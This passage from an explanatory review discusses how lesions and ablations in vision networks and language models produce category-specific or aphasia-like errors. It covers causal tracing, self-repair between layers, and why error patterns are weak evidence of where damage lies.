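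Topo-Omni developed clusters of units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes, objects or words. To test what the face cluster did, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations of its units:

*v* = average activation for faces − average activation for the other categories

Subtracting a multiple of *v* from the units' activations suppresses the units, and adding one drives them. Both are perturbations rather than ablations, because the units still respond to the picture.

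AlKhamissi and colleagues first suppressed the most selective 10% of the face units in the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images. Accuracy on faces fell almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing body, scene or object units caused only modest drops in face identification. When the researchers then stimulated 15% of the face-selective units, the model classified nearly every picture as a face, whatever it showed. Stimulating the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

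The researchers concluded that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The evidence that the model uses these units is strong, but suppression doesn't quite test what happens without them. If a face unit averages 5 for faces and 1 for other pictures, *v* is 4 for that unit. Subtracting *v* while the model processes a picture of a face lowers the unit to 1, its usual response when there is no face. Later layers then receive a false signal that no face is present, which may override correct information from other units. Mean ablation would be a closer test of necessity.

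The near-zero score fits this interpretation, because a model that had lost all its information about faces and guessed evenly among four categories would still get about a quarter of the faces right. The score suggests instead that the perturbation steered the model away from the answer "face".

The two perturbations also show that one group of units can produce opposite error profiles. The model fails on faces when the face units respond too weakly, but when they respond too strongly it classifies everything as a face, so it does well on faces and fails on bodies, scenes and objects. In the second case, an investigator who assumed that the fault lay in the units for the failing categories would search the body, scene and object units and miss the fault in the face units.

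### Category bias from widespread damage

A network can also favour certain answers when the damage has no particular location. Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, simulated the scattered damage to nerve fibres that follows some head injuries. One of their networks read handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They set a random share of its weights to zero, across all its layers, and tested it on 852 images of each digit:

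| Weights set to zero | Digits reported too often |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0, 4, 9 |
| 40% | 1, 6 and others |
| 60% | 0, 2, 4, 7 |
| 100% | 1 (for every image) |

In the last row, every weight is zero, so the image can't influence the output. Each digit's score depends only on a learned constant that the researchers left intact, and this constant was presumably highest for 1. Partial damage may have a milder form of the same effect, weakening the signal from the image so that the answer depends more on which digits the remaining weights and constants favour. The researchers chose a new random set of weights for each level of damage, so the favoured digits may depend on which weights they removed as well as how many.

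This kind of bias, like ResNet-10's possible shift towards answering "natural", can look like a category-specific deficit. If a network misread many 4s and 7s because it answered "9" too often, someone who knew only which digits it misread might look for damage in the units that recognise them.

Lusch and colleagues found an even clearer example in a network that determines whether two photographs show the same person. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers and outputs "same" if the two lists are close enough together. Heavy damage brought all the lists closer together until the network output "same" for every pair, so it was right about every pair that showed one person and wrong about every pair that showed two. It could no longer match faces or tell them apart, but from the accuracy scores alone, it would seem to have lost only the ability to tell them apart.

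A simple check is to count how often a network gives each answer, correct or not. If a test contains equal numbers of each of the ten digits and the network answers "9" a quarter of the time, at least some of its errors come from a bias towards 9. The same count would show that a model with overactive face units answers "face" too often, but not whether the cause was a small group of overactive units or damage throughout the network.

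Prince and colleagues found no meaningful differences between classes after removing random units. Network size and scoring may explain why this differs from the digit experiment. The digit network had only about 83,000 weights, while AlexNet has tens of millions, and Bullinaria's simulations suggest that random lesions have more erratic effects in small networks. The digit experiment also scored only the first guess, while Prince and colleagues accepted the right answer anywhere in the top five. A mild bias towards one class may push the right answer from first place to second, which counts as an error only in the digit experiment. Random lesions are therefore a useful control, but researchers need to run them on the network they are studying, with the same scoring.

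### What lesions to single layers add

Prince and colleagues compared lesioning the face units in all seven layers with lesioning those in the sixth layer alone. The correlation between a class's activity and its loss of accuracy was −0.61 with all seven layers lesioned and −0.60 with only the sixth. This correlation alone would therefore do little to distinguish a fault in one late layer from a fault throughout the network.

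They also removed the face units from the first five layers and left the sixth intact. The sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other pictures. Someone who assumed locality and recorded only from the sixth layer could easily have blamed its intact face units for the errors.

In a network without feedback, comparing activations with those of an intact copy can show where the damage begins, because the first layer that differs is the first damaged one. However, this method requires an intact copy and relies on recordings from inside the network rather than on its errors. In language models, later layers can also partly make up for a lesion, which further complicates localisation.

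Errors alone can sometimes roughly indicate how deep in the network a fault is. When Seijdel and colleagues removed the last block of ResNet-10, the errors were selective, whereas removing an earlier block made the network put nearly every picture in one category. This fits with Prince and colleagues' other finding that later layers have a larger share of selective units, with stronger preferences. A late fault is more likely to affect one kind of picture, while an early fault is more likely to disrupt features that every category needs. But widespread damage can also make a network give the same answer for everything, as it did in the digit network, so that pattern isn't a reliable sign of an early fault.

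Seijdel and colleagues also checked whether ResNet-10 failed on the same pictures as their patient MS. In the test with natural and manmade scenes, both the damaged and undamaged networks made more errors on the pictures that MS had misjudged. The overlap may therefore only mean that some scenes are hard for both the patient and the network, rather than that they had damage at corresponding stages.

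The link between errors and layers can change with training, even when the network's design stays the same. Dropout in the fifth and last convolutional layer made Zhou and colleagues' network less vulnerable to the removal of single units from that layer, but removing single units from the fourth layer did more harm to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout. The two networks differed by only about two points in overall accuracy, yet a sharp loss on one class would point towards the fifth layer more strongly in the ordinary network than in the one trained with dropout. An investigator can't assume that a map of errors and layers from one network will hold for another of the same type.

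Topo-Omni has a similar ambiguity between its larger parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed face units in the vision encoder and showed that a disturbance there is enough to cause failure on faces alone. But the model's language module also contains clusters that prefer particular visual categories, so the same failure might come from either part, and the experiment doesn't show how to tell which one is at fault.

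Researchers on a project at KU Leuven in Belgium, under way since October 2022, plan to test a large sample of stroke patients on several categories of picture at several levels of difficulty, and then examine how far the processing in deep networks can explain which categories fail together (researchportal.be, *Computational neuropsychology 2.0*). Varying the difficulty may help with the ceiling problem that Laws described, and a large sample avoids relying on rare patients with highly selective deficits. *Pattern of associations across categories in visual recognition* (Soen, Gillebert and Op de Beeck, 2024) starts from the same problem as the project, that researchers still disagree about why certain combinations of deficits occur.

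Such associations could help identify the damaged stage if the overlap between categories changes from layer to layer. In Prince and colleagues' network, pictures of faces, buildings, cats and hammers produced intermingled patterns of activation in early layers and more distinct patterns in later ones. Damage to an early layer should therefore tend to impair several of these categories together, while damage to a late layer should more often impair only one. This prediction would hold for patients only if the brain separates the categories in roughly the same order as the network.

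## Factual recall and the layers that compensate for damage

A language model may give the right colour for the inside of a fruit but the wrong team for a footballer in a particular year. If researchers knew where a model stores each kind of fact, they might trace such errors to a damaged layer. But research since 2022 has found that an edit to any of several layers can change the same fact, and that undamaged layers can partly compensate for a damaged one.

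### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result:

*h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

Here *h*ₙ is the stream after layer *n*. The layer's attention heads contribute *a*ₙ, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its *feed-forward* part contributes *m*ₙ, which it computes for each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The *margin* is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

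In the simple cascade of form, meaning and name, a weak level weakened every level after it. A transformer's layers also run in order, but layer 20 reads the sum of everything that layers 1 to 19 wrote to the residual stream. If layer 10 fails, the output of layers 1 to 9 is still in the stream, and the later layers can still add to it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that recall a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, damages the input and then repairs one internal state at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

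1. Run the model normally and save all its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token put back the state saved from the normal run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns, and do the same for every other layer and token.

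If the probability is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoring one state, that state has recovered half of what the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention contributions only 1.6. They proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at this token, and that attention in later layers carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

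They then tried to change facts at that site. Their editing method, ROME, alters the weights of one feed-forward part so that the model associates, for example, the Space Needle with Paris. In a test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that they had found the right place. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which would make it hard to assign a fact to one layer.

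### Where tracing points and where edits work

If a fact is stored in the layer that tracing picks out, an edit should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They traced each fact, edited it at several different layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability *p* of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

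score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

At layer 6, where researchers usually edit this model, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Scores were also near the ceiling here, averaging above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing never added more than 3.2 points, so the ceiling can't account for tracing's small contribution.

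Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add, because they all write to the same stream. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) looked for the best possible edit at a given location. In the paper's example, edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the edited location held the behaviour.

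When researchers call a layer the site of a fact, they may mean that restoring the layer's state brings the answer back (tracing), that changing its weights changes the answer (editing), or that losing the layer removes the answer. Fault diagnosis depends on the effect of losing the layer, which neither tracing nor editing measures. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores whatever layers 1 to 14 had written at that token, so it shows that the information was present by layer 15 but not which layer supplied it. Even if layer 15 did supply it, another layer might supply it when layer 15 is lost.

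### Direct and total effects

A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output to the residual stream adds to the answer's logit. The *total effect* of ablating it is the change in that logit when the later layers recompute their outputs. If no later component depended on the ablated one, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect.

It often falls by less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined the difference as *self-repair*:

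self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative, because later layers may depend on information from the missing component and perform worse without it.

*The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward output at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together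 made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

An earlier suggestion was that dropout during training teaches models to compensate, but this model had trained without it.

Ablating early layers had large total effects because later layers depended on their output, even though the early layers had almost no direct effect. A component with a small direct effect can therefore still be important, and one with a small total effect can still play a role in the intact model.

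Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of factual prompts. On average, self-repair made up for part of a head's direct effect in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

The variation in repair matters more for selective errors than the average amount of repair does. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron appeared in the list for more than 16% of the tokens. Since different prompts rely on different neurons for repair, there is no reason to expect equal repair for different kinds of fact.

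Some of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head makes everything else 2% larger, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned against treating this figure as precise.

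### Equal damage with unequal backup

An invented example shows how self-repair can produce a category-specific error. Suppose that one component contributes equally to a model's recall of facts about people and facts about places:

| | Facts about people | Facts about places |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before ablation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logits removed by the ablation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logits restored by later layers | 1.6 | 0.2 |
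| Net loss | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Margin after ablation | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The model now fails only on places, although the damaged component served both kinds of fact equally, because the later layers compensated unevenly. These errors could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the component stores facts about places. Matching the two kinds of fact for difficulty would not have prevented this mistake, since they had the same margin before the damage. The mistake comes from the locality assumption, which fails here because the later layers' contribution changed after the damage.

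Two measurements inside the model would show what happened. The component's direct effect is 2.0 for both kinds of fact. Ablating the component while holding all later components at their normal outputs makes both kinds lose 2.0 and fail.

Uneven backup can also hide a component's specialisation. If the component had contributed 2.0 to facts about people and only 0.6 to facts about places, the same repair would leave a net loss of 0.4 for each, and the model would make no errors on either.

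A fault in the later layers that compensate for damage may go unnoticed while the component they back up still works. If those layers could no longer compensate for failed recall of facts about people, errors on people would appear only after that component failed too. Some errors need several faults at once. In narrative tasks, 50 of the 54 lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) involved at least two attention heads, and damaging any one of those heads alone did not produce the target error.

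### Ablations scored by type of fact

Researchers have since tested whether ablations affect some kinds of fact more than others. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. For each relation, they picked the 3,000 feed-forward neurons (less than 0.4% of those in the smaller model) whose activity best distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. They set those neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 other facts with the same relation.

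The ablation lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. But accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one model. Liu and colleagues link the surviving facts to redundancy and self-repair. They also found signs that a fact's sensitivity to the ablation depends on how often it appeared in the training data.

The damage often spread to other relations. Zeroing the neurons for the sport a person plays also hurt answers about playing positions, but zeroing the neurons for playing positions did not hurt answers about sports. Zeroing the neurons for a star's constellation hurt answers about the continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both involve location. Some ablations improved accuracy on other relations. The type of error could therefore lead an engineer to the wrong neurons, as with the insects and the "word units" in Prince and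 colleagues' image network. The spread also followed no consistent pattern across the two sizes of Llama-2.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found a selective effect from ablating just one or two attention heads. They picked heads that seemed to matter for facts tied to a year, such as who was president in 2004, but not for facts that stay the same. The average scores, in per cent, were:

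| Model | Time-specific facts, before and after | Unchanging facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 29.7, 25.6 | 61.8, 61.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4, 19.8 | 62.7, 62.6 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4, 26.0 | 59.8, 60.6 |

The models were much worse at time-specific facts to begin with, so those facts may have been easier to disrupt. Park and colleagues also describe "backup temporal heads", which mattered for many time-specific facts, though for fewer than the main heads did. That difference is not evidence that the backup heads take over when the main heads fail.

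*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) found a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning through linguistic puzzles. Disabling the components selected for recall reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling those selected for reasoning reduced accuracy by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. Random ablations of the same size reduced accuracy by 2% on each. These are total effects, so they could reflect what the components contributed, how well later layers compensated, or both.

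*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) selects heads that are sensitive to the relation in a prompt, then tests them on different facts. It compares ablating these heads with ablating random heads from the same layers whose contributions are about as large, so a larger effect can't come merely from ablating a more influential layer or removing larger contributions. But the network may still compensate for the loss of one head much more than for another, even if their contributions are equally large.

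### What the compensating layers do

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components were already opposing the ablated one, and they oppose it less when its signal disappears. Rushing and Nanda had thought that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

They studied four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the effect on the judgement. Instead of only deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength, *λ*, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about whether the statement is true) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They found that the contribution *E* of a later unit to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

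*E*(*λ*) = *b* + *γλ*

The constant *b* is what the unit contributes without the signal, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *γ* is −0.5. The unit contributes −0.4 when the signal is normal and 0.1 when it is absent, so removing the signal raises the unit's contribution by 0.5. The unit responds to the signal in the same way throughout, although an experimenter who compared only those two points might think it had switched on to repair the damage.

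Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of these and positive in the other 16, which means that those 16 units normally reinforced the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest a far larger share, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Rushing and Nanda ablated heads on general text and expressed rescaling as a share of each head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues also selected units that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so their result may not extend to the noisier repair in general text.

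If compensation does depend on fixed slopes, researchers could estimate the slopes for facts about people and for facts about places in an intact model, then predict which kind of fact would suffer more from a given ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that one slope per unit worked for both true and false statements, but those are two answers to the same task, so the slopes could still differ between kinds of fact.

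Layers also oppose one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. This pattern may explain some self-repair, but not all of it, because GPT-2 models show self-repair without it.

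Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the same quantities as in the invented example, but on a task where the model retrieves a name from the prompt rather than recalling a stored fact. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary". They ablated heads that retrieve the name and accounted for every later change in the margin. Their main comparison used six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order.

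When the ablation removed 0.5 logits, later changes in the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55. Its margin ended up slightly larger than before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues stopped some of the later heads from responding by holding them at their normal outputs:

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
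|---|---|---|
| Logits removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss of margin with all later heads free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with selected backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The suppressing heads normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to give. Once the retrieval heads are gone, the suppressing heads have less to suppress. In the small model, this drop in suppression accounted for most of the repair, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' explanation. The large model had much less suppression to release. Its backup heads still helped, but they recovered a smaller share of the loss.

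Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast when they stored the retrieval heads' weights less precisely, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. This kind of damage is closer than deleting a head to a fault that might occur in practice. About 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. They suggest that compression could impair one ability more than others if it damages the heads that support that ability and compensation is weak, but they have not tested whether this explains the uneven losses that other researchers report.

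It is still unclear how often selective errors in factual recall come from damage to specialised components, and how often they occur because later layers compensate better for some kinds of fact than for others. Gupta and colleagues measured this compensation for one task, while Liu and colleagues compared many kinds of fact but measured only the accuracy that remained after damage. Researchers could combine the two approaches by zeroing the neurons for each kind of fact Liu and colleagues studied while holding later layers at their normal outputs. Any selective errors that disappeared would have come from uneven compensation.

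## Aphasia-like errors in damaged language models

A damaged language model can lose its command of language as well as its facts. It may repeat one sentence endlessly, leave out small words or write fluent nonsense. These faults resemble aphasia, in which brain damage, most often a stroke, impairs language. Clinicians divide aphasia into types by how fluently people speak, how well they understand others and whether they can repeat what they hear. Research on language models has concentrated on two of them:

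- In *Broca's aphasia*, people speak with effort in short phrases and often drop small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". They understand others fairly well.
- In *Wernicke's aphasia*, people speak fluently and sometimes at length, but they say little of substance, use wrong words or sounds, and understand others poorly.

Clinicians have traditionally linked Broca's aphasia to damage near the front of the brain's left side and Wernicke's to damage farther back. A language model might show a similar double dissociation, producing Broca-like text after damage to one part and Wernicke-like text after damage to another. Someone could then infer from the text which part was damaged. A *symptom* here is a type of wrong output, such as a missing word or an off-topic reply, rather than a category of input that the model handles badly.

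### Components ranked by patients' speech

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, reported that damage to selected components does produce such types. They studied OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each of OLMoE's 16 layers, 64 small networks called experts replace the single feed-forward part, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The researchers expected separate experts to make separate functions easier to find. They chose what to damage as follows:

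1. They trained one copy of the model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. The samples came from AphasiaBank, a database of transcribed speech.
2. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which indicates how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error, and ignored the sign.
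3. They added up these products for each component (an expert in OLMoE, a group of feed-forward neurons in OLMo) and ranked the components by the total.
4. They overwrote the weights of the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of components with random numbers.

They then tested the models on the parts of a standard clinical test, the Western Aphasia Battery, that can be given as text. The battery covers spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and combines them into a score out of 100. Clinicians treat a score above 93.8 as normal. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to put them in the aphasia range.

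Scores fell steadily as the damage grew, and they fell further than after damage to the same number of random components. The comparison shows that the ranking picks out components that matter for language, but not that they matter for one type of aphasia in particular. The product of weight and gradient will tend to be large for any component that contributes heavily to processing English text, whether or not the speaker has aphasia. In OLMoE, an expert that the router often selects has more chances to accumulate a high total, while a random expert may go unused for most of the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that routing may partly explain why damage to experts seems to have such localised effects. A stricter control would rank components in the same way using healthy people's speech, then damage the highest-ranked ones.

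The total score also doesn't show the type of aphasia. In the standard battery, spontaneous speech counts for 40 points, and comprehension, repetition and naming count for 20 each. For example, a person with Broca's aphasia might score 16 for speech, 18 for comprehension, 10 for repetition and 10 for naming, while a person with Wernicke's might score 28, 8, 10 and 8. Both would total 54. In OLMoE, damage to the components ranked for Wernicke's aphasia lowered the total faster than damage to those ranked for Broca's, but a faster fall only means more severe damage. In OLMo, the two kinds of damage led to similar final totals.

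A separate classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of the texts it checked, but those texts came from the copies trained on patients' speech, which had no lesions. For the lesioned models, the evidence of aphasia type is a set of answers to one question, "How are you today?", which is suggestive but can't establish the type. OLMoE answered "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." after the Wernicke lesion.

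Wang and colleagues also tested what the components contribute to grammar by disabling one at a time and checking whether the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one was correct. In OLMo, the components ranked for Broca's and for Wernicke's aphasia had very similar profiles across grammatical rules. The profiles differed more in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, where the Broca components mattered more for rules about which nouns a verb requires. These profiles are better evidence than the total scores that the two sets of components have different functions, but only in OLMoE. Broca-like text from OLMo would give little reason to suspect one set over the other.

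### Seven matrices, damaged one at a time

Instead of choosing components with patients' speech, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged every layer in turn and recorded what happened. Their lesions targeted seven matrices of weights that appear in each layer. Four belong to attention:

- The *query* and *key* matrices together determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.
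- The *value* matrix determines what information it takes from them.
- The *output* matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

The other three matrices belong to the feed-forward part. The *up* and *gate* matrices each expand the token's list of numbers, and the layer multiplies the two results after adjusting the *gate* result. The *down* matrix shrinks the product and writes it into the stream.

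Each lesion set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The researchers applied 2,528 such lesions to five models of about one billion parameters each: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3. The damaged models described scenes and memories, answered questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" and repeated words and sentences. A larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms.

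Feed-forward lesions did slightly more harm overall, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, compared with 56.8% after attention lesions. They also more often made the text vague, off-topic or formulaic. A model with a damaged feed-forward gate matrix wrote "the" over and over, while a model with a damaged attention key matrix kept repeating that the boy was pushing the girl.

To measure the difference between the two error profiles, Roll and colleagues compared lesions of the same severity in the same layer of the same model. They combined the differences in symptom rates into one distance:

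distance = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₁²)

Here *d*₁ is the difference in the rate of the first symptom, in percentage points, and so on. The distance was 3.73 points on average, and 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the split into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance, so damage to the two mechanisms produces different patterns of symptoms.

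The results for individual symptoms are less clear. False starts, which the paper counts as a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward damage, although according to the paper's summary, attention damage affects fluency and the form of words more. Of the eight largest differences between the mechanisms, only those in false starts and unclear meaning remained significant after a correction for testing many symptoms.

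### Guessing the damaged mechanism

Roll and colleagues also tested whether a lesion's location can be inferred from the errors it causes. They trained a classifier on the error profiles from some of the models and used it to predict whether each lesion in another model had hit attention or the feed-forward part. The classifier scored 55.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

If the classifier is equally accurate for both mechanisms, its verdict favours one over the other by 0.553 to 0.447, or about 1.24 to one. The errors in the invented network with stages A, B and C gave odds of two to one, which was already weak evidence. The profiles of attention and feed-forward damage differ reliably when averaged over hundreds of lesions, but a single profile provides almost no evidence about which mechanism is at fault.

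The variation between lesions explains the gap between these results. Moving from one level of severity to the next typically shifted the profile by 3.68 points, almost exactly as much as moving from attention to the feed-forward part. The random choice of weights also mattered. In a smaller test on Gemma 3, the profiles of key lesions and feed-forward lesions were 17.3 points apart on average, while two random lesions of the same matrix were 13.5 points apart. Damage is therefore hard to locate when an investigator doesn't know its severity or which weights it hit, because location has a small effect on the profile, about the same size as the effects of these other factors.

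### Symptoms at different depths

The symptoms also varied with the depth of the damaged layer. Missing word endings, missing small words and very short sentences were most common after lesions in the earliest layers. Several symptoms of lost meaning, such as unclear or wrong words, occurred mostly after lesions in the first half of the model. Malformed words and false starts peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through.

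This order is surprising if one expects a model to process the form of words before their meaning. Roll and colleagues speculate that later layers resemble the final steps of speaking because they are closer to the model's choice of the next token. Early layers might settle meaning and grammar, leaving later ones to produce the words.

The depth at which a symptom peaks could help to locate a fault, but the peaks can make small differences look large. The researchers rescaled each symptom's rates so that the lowest at any depth became 0 and the highest became 1, which makes a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% look the same as a rise from 10% to 30%. Symptoms in the form of words, which the battery calls phonological, had an average rate of only 0.2% across the lesioned outputs, so their late peak is based on few cases. Even when the damage is at the depth where a rare symptom is most common, most outputs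 will not show it.

Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers caused almost no symptoms, so an absence of symptoms doesn't rule out a fault there. The fault might affect an ability that the 21 symptoms don't cover, such as factual recall.

### Comparison with patients and with undamaged models

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 pieces of speech from AphasiaBank in the same way, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy people. To make the tasks more alike, they also compared only the stories people told with the longer texts the models wrote. The average rates of each group of symptoms, in per cent, were:

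| Symptoms | AphasiaBank stories | Lesioned models | Undamaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Form of words | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, set phrases, off-topic replies | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

People with aphasia have trouble with meaning, grammar and fluency, while the models mostly repeat themselves or wander off the subject. For locating faults, the last column matters more, because it shows that the undamaged models repeated themselves and wandered almost as much as the lesioned ones. A small model that always picks the most probable next token easily falls into loops. The lesioned models' averages include mild lesions and lesions in late layers, and subtracting the undamaged models' rates hardly changed the difference between feed-forward and attention damage. Still, looping text is a poor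 sign of damage. A fluency symptom is a better sign because the undamaged models almost never showed one in these texts, though few lesioned outputs did either.

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In 561 texts labelled by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people's speech, compared with three pairs in the models' text. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

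Some resemblances to particular types of aphasia remained. The researchers compared the shapes of the profiles on a scale where 1 means identical. Key lesions scored 0.81 with anomic aphasia, a mild type in which people have trouble finding words, but they also scored 0.70 with healthy speech. The best match for Broca's aphasia was damage to the gate matrix, at 0.67, while damage to the other six matrices scored between 0.49 and 0.62. The gate lesion is therefore not a distinctive match for Broca's aphasia, since other lesions match nearly as well.

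### The automated scorer and larger models

These results also depend on Gemini's scoring. Roll and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 4, score 300 outputs for ten of the symptoms. It agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the labels, but most symptoms are absent from most outputs, so two models can agree often without identifying the same faults. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.455. A third model, Qwen, scored 0.026 on a similar set.

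On a balanced sample, the difference between key and feed-forward lesions was about as large in Gemma 4's scores as in Gemini's, but different symptoms accounted for it. Simple measures that need no judge, such as word variety and repetition, also separated the two kinds of lesion. The evidence that attention and feed-forward damage differ is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they differ. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis, which starts from particular symptoms.

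The effects shrank in larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, removing 25% of the weights in the gate matrices made 41% of outputs loop, compared with 2% for the key matrices. The larger model may have other layers that do similar work, or later layers may make up for the loss through self-repair. An error profile measured with single-layer lesions in a small model therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a larger one, where the same fault might produce no symptoms.

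### Searching for a chosen symptom

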